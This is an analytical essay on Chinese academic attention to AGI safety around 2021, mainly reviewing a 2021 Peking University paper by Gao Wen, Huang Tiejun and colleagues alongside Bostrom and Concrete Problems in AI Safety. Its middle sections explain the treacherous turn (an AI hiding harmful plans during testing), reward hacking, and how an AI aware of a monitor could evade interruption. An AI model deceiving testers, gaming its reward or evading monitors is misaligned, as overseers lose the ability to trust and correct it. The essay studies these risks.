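# Chinese academic attention to AGI safety in the early 2020s, compared with Western research

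## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. AGI safety is research on keeping such a system, or a more capable one, under control and in line with human interests. Sheehan (2024), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in the essay *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that some leading Western AI scientists had warned for years that future systems could cause a catastrophe, but outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists shared the worry. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven Chinese scientists (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) wrote that China lagged somewhat behind the international frontier on AGI safety, and that its academics and companies concentrated on developing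 AI and rarely attended to making AGI safe. Gao Wen, the paper's last-listed author, directed a major AI laboratory and was a dean at Peking University.

Put generally, the claim is that around 2021 Chinese academia paid little attention to AGI safety relative to the West. The West here means institutions in North America, Europe and Australasia, and affiliation decides who belongs to it: a Chinese citizen at Stanford falls on the Western side. The claim bundles together three assertions:

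1. Attention was low in absolute terms. Few people in Chinese academia worked on AGI safety or wrote about it.
2. Attention was lower than in the West.
3. The neglect concerned AGI safety in particular, and not AI safety at large.

Any of these assertions could be true while another is false. Attention could have been low in China and just as low everywhere else. This is plausible, since Toner and Acharya (2022) estimated in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that all safety research might make up less than 1 percent of AI research worldwide. China could also have had fewer AGI safety papers than the United States but a similar share of its own output, so the result may depend on whether one compares numbers or shares. And a country could publish many papers on making image classifiers reliable and none on superintelligence. The word "rarely" sets no threshold, so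 judging the first assertion is partly a matter of opinion.

### Strong AI and anquan

One of the two common Chinese names for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence", which the AGI researcher Pei Wang proposed. For *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, Kuo interviewed William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two Georgetown University analysts who have gone through thousands of Chinese AI documents. They report that authors use the Chinese term interchangeably with the English one, and they advise readers not to dwell on nuances of wording.

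That seems right for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but it is less certain for the other name, *qiang rengong zhineng* or "strong AI", which can also imply consciousness. English has the same ambiguity. In July 2022, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* gave "strong AI" as a synonym but added that some academic sources reserve it for programs that experience sentience or consciousness. Liu and colleagues use "strong AI" in their Chinese title and "artificial general intelligence" in the English one, and they write that AGI stresses the existence of consciousness. So a Chinese scientist who dismisses strong AI may be dismissing conscious machines, and may have no view on whether a very capable system without consciousness would be dangerous. The usual Western arguments for danger require only capability and a badly chosen goal.

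The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, causes more difficulty because it also means "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security as the prevention of attacks that compromise the systems themselves. Liu and colleagues chose "security" for their English title, although much of what they discuss, including machines that improve themselves beyond human understanding, would be called "safety" in English.

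Confusion over *anquan* can also lead readers to overestimate Chinese concern about AGI. Soon after 2021, China's internet regulator required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms. Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. Anyone who counted Chinese documents containing "AI" and *anquan* would include those rules and get a quite inflated idea of how much China worried about AGI.

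### Broad and narrow safety

English-language authors also use "AI safety" inconsistently. Toner and Acharya, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define it as research to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems. They look at three areas: robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (how a trained model produces its outputs) and reward learning (how a system can learn its objective from people instead of having a programmer specify it). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), by contrast, describes AI safety as the field that "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI". The first definition is AI safety in the broad sense, because it covers any AI system, while the second is close to AGI safety.

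*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, illustrates the difference. It deals with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees nothing odd but a classifier gets them wrong. A standard image classifier labelled 76.7 percent of clean images correctly, but only 14.5 percent of one set of slightly altered images. When Liao and colleagues trained a second network to restore the original pixels, the classifier's accuracy on those altered images rose only to 20.0 percent, because the small disturbance that remained grew as it passed through the classifier's layers. They therefore trained the second network to make the classifier's high-level response to the cleaned image match its response to the original. This defence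 took first place in a competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The paper by Liao and colleagues is good safety research in the broad sense. But the uses they give as their reason for concern are identity authentication and autonomous driving, and their method does not depend on whether anyone ever builds AGI. A count of safety papers would therefore include it only under the broad definition.

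The boundary is not always clear. Liu and colleagues name uninterpretable models as one source of AGI risk, which would put much ordinary interpretability research within or close to the narrow sense. Alignment, meaning the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, can also fall on either side, because the system could be a household robot or a superintelligence. Aligning the robot may be only a minor engineering problem, while many Western writers on AGI see aligning a superintelligence as most of the problem.

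### Two Western works

Liu and colleagues cite two works that did much to shape Western discussion of AGI safety, one by a philosopher and the other mostly by machine-learning researchers.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. A superintelligence is an AI system that surpasses humans in every area of intelligence. Bostrom argues that one could follow quickly once machines reach the human level. This reasoning goes back to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes every human at intellectual activities would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called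 this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Bostrom's control problem begins with Good's proviso. A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating anyone. Whatever its final goal, it will usually be better able to achieve it by staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged and acquiring resources, and people may be in the way of all three. Specifying a harmless goal is also harder than it looks. In one example in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), the sponsor of an AI wants it to please him, and the AI finds that the surest way to do so is to turn him into a grinning idiot.

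Testing may not help, because an AI that is still weak has a reason to hide a harmful plan until nobody can resist it. Bostrom calls this manoeuvre the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour later. If that is right, people have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists. In its description of Bostrom's book, the publisher asks whether designers could set the initial conditions so that an intelligence explosion is survivable.

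Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), most of them at Google and the AI company OpenAI, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for machine-learning researchers who might accept every step of this argument but not know what to do about it. Their subject was "accidents", by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

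- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot stop to ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
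- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the designers know the right objective, or can at least consult someone who does, but checking against it takes too many resources to do often. The last two problems come from the learning process and can occur even when the objective is correct.

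Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated public discussion, and say people can discuss accidents productively without invoking such scenarios. Olah (2016) was blunter in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper on Google's research blog. Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that concerns needed a basis in real machine-learning research.

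Work on side effects is a fair example of how Bostrom's worry about machines indifferent to what humans value became a question that a graduate student can study with experiments. Suppose a designer wants a robot to avoid disturbing its surroundings. She might subtract from its reward a penalty d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the room's current state and its state when the robot arrived. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. She could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. This works better, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, doing nothing could mean dropping it. The research problem is to choose a suitable baseline and measure of distance.

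*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small simulated environments for testing problems of this kind. One task requires the system to get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible on the way. Two existing learning algorithms collected the visible reward quite well but failed where that reward left out something the designers cared about. This was to be expected, since neither algorithm had a way to notice the omission.

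Toner and Acharya credit *Concrete Problems* with converting philosophical concerns into technical problems, which Amodei and colleagues expected to grow in importance as AI advanced. But researchers can work on distributional shift, one of these problems, without thinking about AGI. A Chinese paper that builds on *Concrete Problems* is therefore weaker evidence of attention to AGI safety than one that takes up Bostrom's control problem.

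### The period and the evidence

The background to this period is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's aims as keeping pace with the world's most advanced levels by 2020, achieving major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The passage on uncertainties lists job disruption, effects on legal and social theories, privacy violations and difficulties in international relations, but not loss of human control over a machine. The plan does call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, but Sheehan, who traces a very similar phrase through years of party leaders' statements, thinks the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

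Sheehan dates the first public concern among China's scientific elite to about 2020. Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an account of how China's national AI safety body came about, traces it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Here, "the early 2020s" means 2020 to 2022. The period ends with OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Chinese discussion of AI safety picked up very quickly after that, so what a Chinese scientist said in June 2023 is poor evidence of what his colleagues thought in 2021.

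Several kinds of evidence survive from those years, and they bear on different parts of the claim. Statements by scientists can show that senior people were worried, or that they thought their colleagues were not, but not how many colleagues were unconcerned. An author who wants more research on a subject also has some incentive to call the existing research thin. Philosophical writing matters because the claim is about academia, which includes more than computer scientists.

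Publication counts are the most direct way to compare China with the West because they measure both on the same scale. But counting papers by topic reveals little about why researchers wrote them. Toner and Acharya found that much of the reward-learning research they had gathered seemed to have aims other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Surveys can capture beliefs that researchers never publish, but a researcher may rate the danger as high and never work on it. Records of translations, lectures and institutions show what Chinese students could read, whom they could hear and where they might find work on AGI safety, but it is harder to determine how many students took these opportunities.

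## The 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues

Liu Yuqing and six colleagues submitted the paper in April 2021, and it appeared online on 1 June. All seven worked in Peking University's computer science department. Liu is the first author, but the paper's authority comes from the two senior scientists listed last, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen.

### The authors, the project and the journal

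Gao is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and holds a named chair at Peking University (PKU News, *Gao Wen*, 2023). DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) mentions him in connection with a study session on AI that Xi Jinping led for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Leading experts lecture at such sessions. *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education*, a government document translated by CSET, lists Gao as deputy chief of an AI advisory group at the ministry and a former deputy director of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research. These roles put him in a good position to know what Chinese AI researchers were working on.

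Huang is a professor at Peking University and the chairman and former president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute founded in 2018. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 newspaper article in which he asked whether humans could build a "superbrain". Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain, and he expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could do so. He hoped that humanity would merge into the superbrain's further evolution, though he conceded that it might bring angels or devils. Liu and colleagues cited the newspaper article in 2021.

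The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded the 2021 paper through consulting project 2019-ZD-01, whose title translates roughly as "strategic research on the *anquan* and the self-reliant, controllable development of new-generation AI". Zhu and Wang (2021) say the Academy launched it as a major project in March 2019. Their own paper from the project, *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence*, covers the detection of fake or forbidden online content, including content that fails political requirements. In *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Gao Lei (a different person from Gao Wen), Fu and colleagues (2021) discuss China's dependence on foreign chips and software, a problem they call urgent because of trade friction with the United States. *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned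 System Cooperation*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), covers groups of unmanned vehicles and craft that operate together. AGI was thus one topic in a project that dealt largely with security and self-reliance.

All these papers appeared in the same issue of *Strategic Study of CAE*, a Chinese-language journal supervised by the Academy. It mainly publishes the findings of strategic consulting, and its stated aims include guiding industry and informing government decisions, so machine-learning researchers are not its main intended readers. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues cover so much in seven pages and report no experiments and prove no theorems. It also means that officials and planners could have come across Bostrom's arguments in a journal meant for them.

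### The key sentence

In the last paragraph of the introduction, Liu and colleagues write that China is behind the international frontier on AGI safety, with "a certain gap" between them. They say Chinese academia and industry mostly concentrate on developing AI and "rarely attend to the value of and need for" measures that would make AGI safe.

The adverb is *hen shao*, which means "rarely" or "very little". This is stronger than saying that AGI safety got less attention than AI development, which would be true of every country. "A certain gap" is mild, and could mean a lag of one year or ten. Gao, Huang and their colleagues compare China's progress with the frontier, but they never say how often Western academics think about AGI safety, though readers may naturally infer that Westerners do so more often.

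The authors support the sentence with no count, survey or citation. Their introduction draws on ten references, and this paragraph uses none of them.

In the preceding paragraph of their paper, Gao, Huang and colleagues briefly list foreign activity, starting with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, followed by an American commission, a European Union expert group and military work on topics such as anomaly detection and trust between humans and machines. The commission is a poor example of safety work. They call it the *rengong zhineng anquan weiyuanhui*, which a reader could easily take to mean "AI safety commission". Its real name was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Zhu and Wang describe its final report as a plan to preserve American dominance in AI. Liu and colleagues present the European group as a means of gaining influence over the rules for the technology.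 Only *Concrete Problems* has much to do with AGI safety, and most of the problems in it also concern ordinary systems.

Such statements are also common in the genre. Zhu and Wang say the United States is absolutely leading in their field. Shi and colleagues call safety research in their own field embryonic, although they are not comparing countries there. Gao Lei and colleagues see a large gap in chips and basic components, but they do give figures: Chinese chip manufacturing was two generations behind, and suppliers of basic algorithms and software platforms made up only 4 percent of the relevant group of Chinese AI firms. Authors who advise a government on where to invest need to show that something is missing. Liu and colleagues go on to say that the training of AGI specialists falls clearly short of what the field needs, and they call for more specialists, especially home-grown ones.

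It would be unfair to dismiss the sentence for these reasons, because it is hard to cite evidence that a subject is being neglected. Huang had also recently co-written a review of related work, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), which covered the ethical principles issued by Chinese government bodies, research institutes and companies, along with projects on AI governance technology. So he knew that Chinese institutions were active on AI ethics when he put his name to the claim that they rarely thought about making AGI safe. The 2021 paper does not cite this review, though doing so would have helped to distinguish AI ethics from AGI safety. The sentence is best treated as testimony from well-informed people who had some interest in the answer and did not explain how they had reached it.

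### Three sources of risk

Liu and colleagues trace the danger of AGI to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control.

Their best example for interpretability is a machine that diagnoses patients. Its makers can estimate from statistics how often it is right, but they do not know which facts about a patient led to a particular diagnosis, so they cannot rule out that something irrelevant influenced it. The machine is "brain-like", meaning that its hardware imitates the brain's structure and its parts communicate through brief pulses, or spikes. Gao, Huang and their colleagues add that some pattern of noise might change the machine's answer while leaving the signal's peaks and troughs in place.

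This concern is reasonable, and it resembles the problem of adversarial examples, which Liao and colleagues tried to defend against. But the discussion around it is hard to follow because it moves within a few lines from deepfakes that deceive people, to attacks that deceive classifiers, and then to the tendency of image generators to leave out whatever is too difficult to draw.

As examples of unreliable algorithms and hardware, Gao, Huang and their colleagues cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store, and the American "flash crash", in which a false assumption led to badly wrong share prices. They put the loss in the crash at more than a trillion dollars, but do not mention that the market recovered most of it the same day. They also expect hackers to attack AGI once it is widely used. All of these failures can happen without AGI, which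 would increase the risk only because people would rely on it for more.

The argument specific to AGI is in the section on consciousness. Gao, Huang and colleagues argue that humans can control the first version of a self-developing system well enough, but that an AGI could design the rules of its own further evolution, perhaps far more efficiently than humans could. The rest of the argument is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, although they do not mention Good.

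That argument requires only that a system be good at designing systems, not that it be conscious. Gao, Huang and their colleagues nevertheless say that a conscious AGI would share information with others, understand the world better and change it more efficiently, and gradually take over human activities. They also ask whether such a machine would be a legal subject or someone's property. This is a fair legal question, but it has little to do with whether anyone could stop the machine.

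*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares the three sources with an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. Interpretability fits under assurance and reliability under robustness. Consciousness matches specification less well, because specification is the problem of giving a system the objective one really wants, and a system can have the wrong objective without being conscious. Liu and colleagues address this problem only near the end, when they discuss motivation.

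### Rising water and the treacherous turn

Gao, Huang and their colleagues next offer what they call a system for assessing risk along the dimensions of capability, motivation and behaviour. It has no scale, threshold or test, so an engineer could not use it to assess anything. Each dimension serves to present an idea from a Western book.

On capability, Liu and colleagues use an image by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which they take from *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark. Human abilities form a landscape in which the height of each place represents how difficult that task is for a computer. Water covers whatever computers can already do, and it keeps rising. The critical moment comes when the water reaches the ability to design AI, because computers then replace humans in controlling the design of algorithms, which is what makes the water rise.

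The image makes Good's argument easy to grasp. Gao, Huang and their colleagues expect productivity and living standards to change dramatically after the critical point, but they warn that nobody could guarantee the reliability of algorithms that AI had designed.

Gao, Huang and their colleagues motivate their work with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a weak AI conceals a harmful plan until it is too strong to stop. It hides the plan because people would switch it off or alter it if they found out. It gets better at hiding the plan as it grows more intelligent, so its record of good behaviour improves as it becomes more dangerous.

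The consequence for testing is easiest to see with a little probability. Let G be good behaviour in the laboratory. After seeing G, the odds that a system is safe should be

odds(safe | G) = odds(safe) × P(G | safe) / P(G | dangerous).

If a dangerous system is as likely as a safe one to behave well in a test, good behavior is no evidence that a system is safe. This is an extreme case, because a dangerous AI might not be clever enough to deceive anyone, or it might slip up, and then the test would provide some evidence. But the test becomes less informative as the AI becomes more capable, which is when people most need it.

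Liu and colleagues use Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" but keep little of his argument. In their account, there is no need to worry while AI is weak and under human control, but once it surpasses humans in every respect and is conscious as they are, it becomes hard to judge whether it will keep obeying. They do not suggest that the AI might have been pretending earlier. A reader would take the danger to be that a loyal AI could become disloyal when it gains consciousness. In Bostrom's argument, the AI may never have been loyal, and it does not need to become conscious.

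The missing consequence appears under behaviour, in different terms. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may have different interests and more information, as when a company's owners rely on its manager. Bostrom describes two such problems in the making of a superintelligence. The project's funders have to make sure that its developers serve the funders' interests, which is a familiar problem with known remedies. The developers have to make sure that the AI serves their own interests, and here the usual remedies may fail.

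Liu and colleagues discuss only the relation between humans and the AI. They say that an AGI can devise different strategies from its own analysis and knowledge, so people cannot infer its later reliability from how it behaves in early tests. The conclusion is Bostrom's, and it follows from his premises. However, a system that can choose among strategies might still be honest in all of them, so the inference also requires a motive for behaving differently under observation. Bostrom supplies that motive with the treacherous turn, which Liu and colleagues introduce one paragraph earlier but do not connect to this argument. They also give no citation for the principal-agent passage.

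### Safeguards for the research stage

The countermeasures come in two groups, one for research and one for application. Most of the paper's original contribution is in the research group, which starts from the view that a brain-like machine is one of the basic routes to AGI. Two of the four works by Huang in the reference list are on such machines. Gao, Huang and their colleagues expect finer analysis of animal and human brains to become possible within about twenty years and to provide the structure for future neural networks, so they think cognitive neuroscience should guide the design of AGI.

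They also want to build AGI on meta-learning, which means training a system to use past experience to learn new tasks faster. They hope this will make models easier to interpret and let AGI learn to learn and develop autonomous consciousness as humans do. Yet uncontrollable autonomous consciousness is one of their three sources of risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers a charitable reading, in which "consciousness" in this proposal means something like the structure of thought that lets people learn from few examples, while elsewhere it means an ability to escape control. The same writer objects that, even on this reading, a general learning mechanism could be more abstract than a set of specialised ones and therefore harder to interpret.

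Liu and colleagues make more concrete proposals for controlling an AGI's values. They picture a system in which one network holds its values and another carries out its actions. The first network's reasoning is hard to constrain, so they would place explicit rules on the second and check every action against them. They would also add trusted computing, an existing defence against malicious code that they compare to an immune system. It would monitor the AGI's actions over time, judge whether they fit acceptable values, and interrupt the system from outside if they did not.

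A harmful plan can consist of individually harmless steps, such as renting servers, hiring people and ordering chemicals, so rules that check each action separately may not detect it. The analysis over time is presumably meant to deal with this, but someone would have to specify what a harmful sequence looks like. Bostrom's argument about testing also applies to monitoring. An AI that knew about the monitor would have reason to behave acceptably until the interruption no longer worked.

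A monitor that stops a bad action in progress does not depend on predicting future conduct from past conduct, so Liu and colleagues do not contradict themselves outright. The essay on Chinese scientists compares their ideas with what Western researchers now call AI control, the study of ways to use systems safely without trusting them. But Liu and colleagues never ask how well such a monitor would work on a system more intelligent than its designers, which in their terms is the case that matters.

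Standardisation is the other contribution not drawn from Bostrom. Gao, Huang and their colleagues propose standards for model design, training methods, datasets and safety guarantees. They want to standardise models and training mainly because it would make networks easier to move between machines and let chips run them faster, and they cite the software that speeds up a common image-processing operation on graphics processors. These are good reasons for an AI industry to have standards, but they concern efficiency, and anyone who fears an AGI that nobody can control might prefer that training did not get faster. Standard datasets would improve the quality and security of data, which is a modest benefit for safety. Gao and his co-authors describe standards for safety itself as the strongest guarantee against the risks, but they do not propose any specific ones.

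### Choosing an AGI's motives

For the application stage, Gao, Huang and colleagues first propose safeguards against deepfakes, flaws in systems such as automated driving and remote medicine, and malicious components from outside suppliers. They then take up Bostrom's question of how to give a superintelligence motives that make it unwilling to harm people. This is an odd place for the question, because by their own account people have to choose the motives in advance, and by the time anyone applies an AGI it may be too late to do so.

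Liu and colleagues reproduce all four of Bostrom's methods:

- Direct specification: programmers write down what the AI must do or aim for. They can give it rules, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, or a goal to achieve.
- Domesticity: programmers shape the AI's final goal so that it has little ambition and keeps its activities within narrow limits of its own accord.
- Augmentation: developers start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent.
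- Indirect normativity: programmers specify a procedure for working out what the standards should be, and leave the AI to carry it out.

Gao, Huang and colleagues are clearest about direct specification. They object that Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human but gives no way to weigh one harm against another, no definition of "harm" or "human", and no reason to disregard animals with feelings and digital minds. Programmers would need to write detailed rules for extremely varied situations and get them right the first time, which the group thinks hardly possible under present conditions. All of these objections are in *Superintelligence*. They also weaken the case for the explicit rules that the group recommended for the research stage.

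A goal is no easier to specify than a rule. For example, an AI whose goal is to keep people smiling could make them happy, or it could stimulate their facial muscles. Liu and colleagues conclude that the code has to describe the goal precisely.

Bostrom takes the example further and reaches a more worrying conclusion. If the designers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the designers ask for happiness instead of smiles, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each correction is more precise than the last but still fails, because the AI searches for the most effective way to satisfy the literal instruction. A reader of the Chinese paper could conclude that more careful programming would solve the problem, which Bostrom wants readers to doubt.

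Gao, Huang and their colleagues give domesticity and indirect normativity one sentence each, with no example. On augmentation, they repeat Bostrom's main worry, that the agent's good motives may not survive a great increase in its intelligence.

They then turn to what Bostrom calls value loading, the problem of getting human values into a machine. An AI may face infinitely many situations, so nobody can list the right response to each in a table, and nobody can watch its motives all the time. The values must take a more abstract form, such as formulas or rules. Liu and colleagues suggest that an evolutionary algorithm might find these by generating rules at random, scoring them with an evaluation function and discarding those that score low. They also suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise its total reward, might let an agent accumulate values as it learns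 to solve problems.

Bostrom discusses both methods and considers neither promising. A powerful evolutionary search may find something that scores well on the formal test but is not what anyone wanted. (The evaluation function would also have to capture human values already, which was the original problem.) A reinforcement learner may discover that the surest way to get more reward is to take control of the reward signal. *Concrete Problems* gives the simple example of a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. Gao, Huang and their colleagues cite both Bostrom and *Concrete Problems*, but call the evolutionary method feasible and do not mention either objection.

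*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the paper "rather meandering" and cites the next passage as a puzzling example. After proposing evolution and reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues suddenly say that people acquired their values through a very long evolution of human genes, that reproducing this process would be extremely difficult, and that the mechanism could work only in whole-brain emulation. The jump is easier to understand after reading *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom goes through the possible methods of value loading one at a time and explains what is wrong with each. One method is to copy the way humans pick up values from experience, and the remark about emulation applies only to that method. Liu and colleagues compress the survey so much that an objection to one method looks like an objection to all of them.

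Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer. Gao, Huang and their colleagues follow Bostrom in listing three requirements: scanning the brain in fine detail, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model. They say this would take high-throughput microscopes and supercomputers. Bostrom thought that an emulation might keep the motives of the person it was copied from. But he also feared that work towards emulation would first produce machines that use some of the brain's design without being faithful copies, and that these could be less safe than AI built on other principles. The brain-like machines that Gao, Huang and their colleagues favour seem to be of this kind, but they do not mention Bostrom's objection.

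Their concluding section is the most alarming part of the paper and one of the closest to Bostrom. They write that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default outcome will inevitably be disaster. Humanity should therefore, in their view, set the initial conditions for a controlled explosion, to get a result it wants or can at least accept. They give no source for this. Bostrom had argued at length that catastrophe was a plausible default, but he left more room for doubt than "inevitably" does. In the same section, they say that, to protect privacy, AGI should only serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. It is hard to see how a system that obeyed this could be the self-developing AGI described earlier in the paper.

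### The references

A reference list is a rough guide to what authors had in mind, and this one is short enough to classify completely. The counts below group the cited works by language.

| Type of source | Chinese | English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal and magazine articles | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Conference papers and preprints | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Books | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Newspaper and online news articles | 2 | 0 | 2 |
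| Government documents and institutional reports | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 23 |

The labels in the journal's English version of the list are unreliable for anyone repeating the count. Asimov's *I, Robot* is labelled "Chinese", while a Chinese survey of deepfake detection has no label. The two errors happen to cancel out, so the total is 13 either way.

Seven of the Chinese sources discuss the nature or prospects of AGI and brain-like machines, three deal with policy, two with the rocket and the stock market, and one with deepfakes. None is mainly about controlling AGI. The closest is a short 2018 article in which the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua advised against research on strong AI. Huang replied to that article. By contrast, three of the ten English sources, *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems*, discuss at length how advanced AI could go wrong. The other seven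 are four works on deepfakes and machine-learning methods, an American bill, Asimov's stories and an article by Huang.

This pattern fits the claim that Chinese academics rarely wrote about AGI safety, but it is weak evidence because Gao, Huang and their colleagues both made the claim and chose the references. They may have overlooked Chinese work or thought it not worth citing.

Liu and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* five times and every other source once. They cite *Concrete Problems* in the introduction and credit it to an American "OpenAI team". This is mostly wrong, since only one of the six authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation. Three gave Google Brain, one Stanford and one Berkeley. Dario Amodei, the first-named author, moved to OpenAI soon afterwards, which may explain the mistake. More importantly, Liu and colleagues say only that the team analysed safety problems that might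 arise as AI develops. They do not name or discuss the five problems, even where their own topics overlap with them. Reward hacking would have been relevant to reinforcement learning, and scalable oversight to their remark that people cannot watch an AI's motives all the time.

The paper's discussion of Western work on AGI safety therefore draws largely on one book, *Superintelligence*. Gao, Huang and their colleagues had clearly read parts of it with some care, because they reproduce its categories accurately and in some detail. But they never disagree with Bostrom, and they do not seem to notice where their own plans conflict with his arguments. The newest Western work on AGI risk in their reference list is *Life 3.0*, from 2017. By 2021 Western researchers had published several more years of work, including experiments such as those in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The list is short, so it does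 not prove that Gao and his colleagues had missed all this work. But the picture they give of the international frontier was about four years old, which is stronger evidence of the lag than the sentence asserting it.

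## What scientists and observers said about Chinese attention to AGI

Three years before he co-wrote the 2021 paper, Huang Tiejun debated strong AI with Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, in the *Communications of the China Computer Federation*, a magazine for computer scientists. Zhou said that mainstream AI research does not aim at strong AI, and he advised against pursuing it. Huang replied that nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence.

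By June 2015, an American blogger's essay on superintelligence had recently spread widely on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. That month, Wang Weilian, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, asked in a column for the magazine whether the theory of a technological singularity was science or junk science. He felt that someone who worked in AI ought to clear things up, and he found the popular account of superintelligence unscientific.

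### Zhou and Huang

Zhou was well placed to say what mainstream researchers worked on. Nanjing University's *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization*, which reproduces a 2017 *People's Daily* profile, lists his senior posts at two leading international AI conferences. His machine-learning textbook had gone through more than 20 printings in about a year. In the profile, Zhou describes strong AI as the kind seen in science fiction films and says that scientists mostly study weak AI, which imitates particular human abilities.

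He explained his reasoning in a panel discussion that *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022) recorded for the journal *National Science Review*. He said computer scientists want tools that obey and help people. A tool does not need self-consciousness, just as an aircraft does not need to fly like a bird. A self-conscious machine, however, might disobey people or even take their place on the planet. So, in his view, strong AI would be gravely dangerous and give computer scientists nothing they need.

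According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang predicted in the 2015 article on the "superbrain" that machines would overtake people because engineers could copy the functions of the brain, data for machine learning kept accumulating, and machine components were better than neurons. Machines could also run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves. If Huang was right, researchers who followed Zhou's advice would only leave strong AI for others to build.

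Huang had more to lose from Zhou's advice than most, since he worked on brain-like machines and regarded them as a route to AGI. His reply is also too strong, because whether people can stop building something depends on laws, money and agreements as well as on what is technically possible. Huang later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, which suggests he didn't think restraint was hopeless.

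Huang's position gives people much more reason to study safeguards than Zhou's does, because anyone who expects strong AI to arrive regardless should want to know how to control it. Both men thought that strong AI could be dangerous, but only Huang went on to co-write a paper about controlling it.

### AGI as impossible

Some scientists thought there would be no strong AI to control. Bin Liu of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, argued this in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"* (2021), shortly before Gao, Huang and their colleagues submitted their paper. Bin Liu uses the philosopher John Searle's terms, in which weak AI behaves as if it had human intelligence, while strong AI actually has it.

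In Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers convince the people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Bin Liu uses this to argue that passing a conversation test does not prove understanding, and that the lack of a valid test holds back the development of strong AI. Liu also repeats the comparison between aircraft and birds, and adds that philosophers often cite Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that a machine cannot have human consciousness or understanding.

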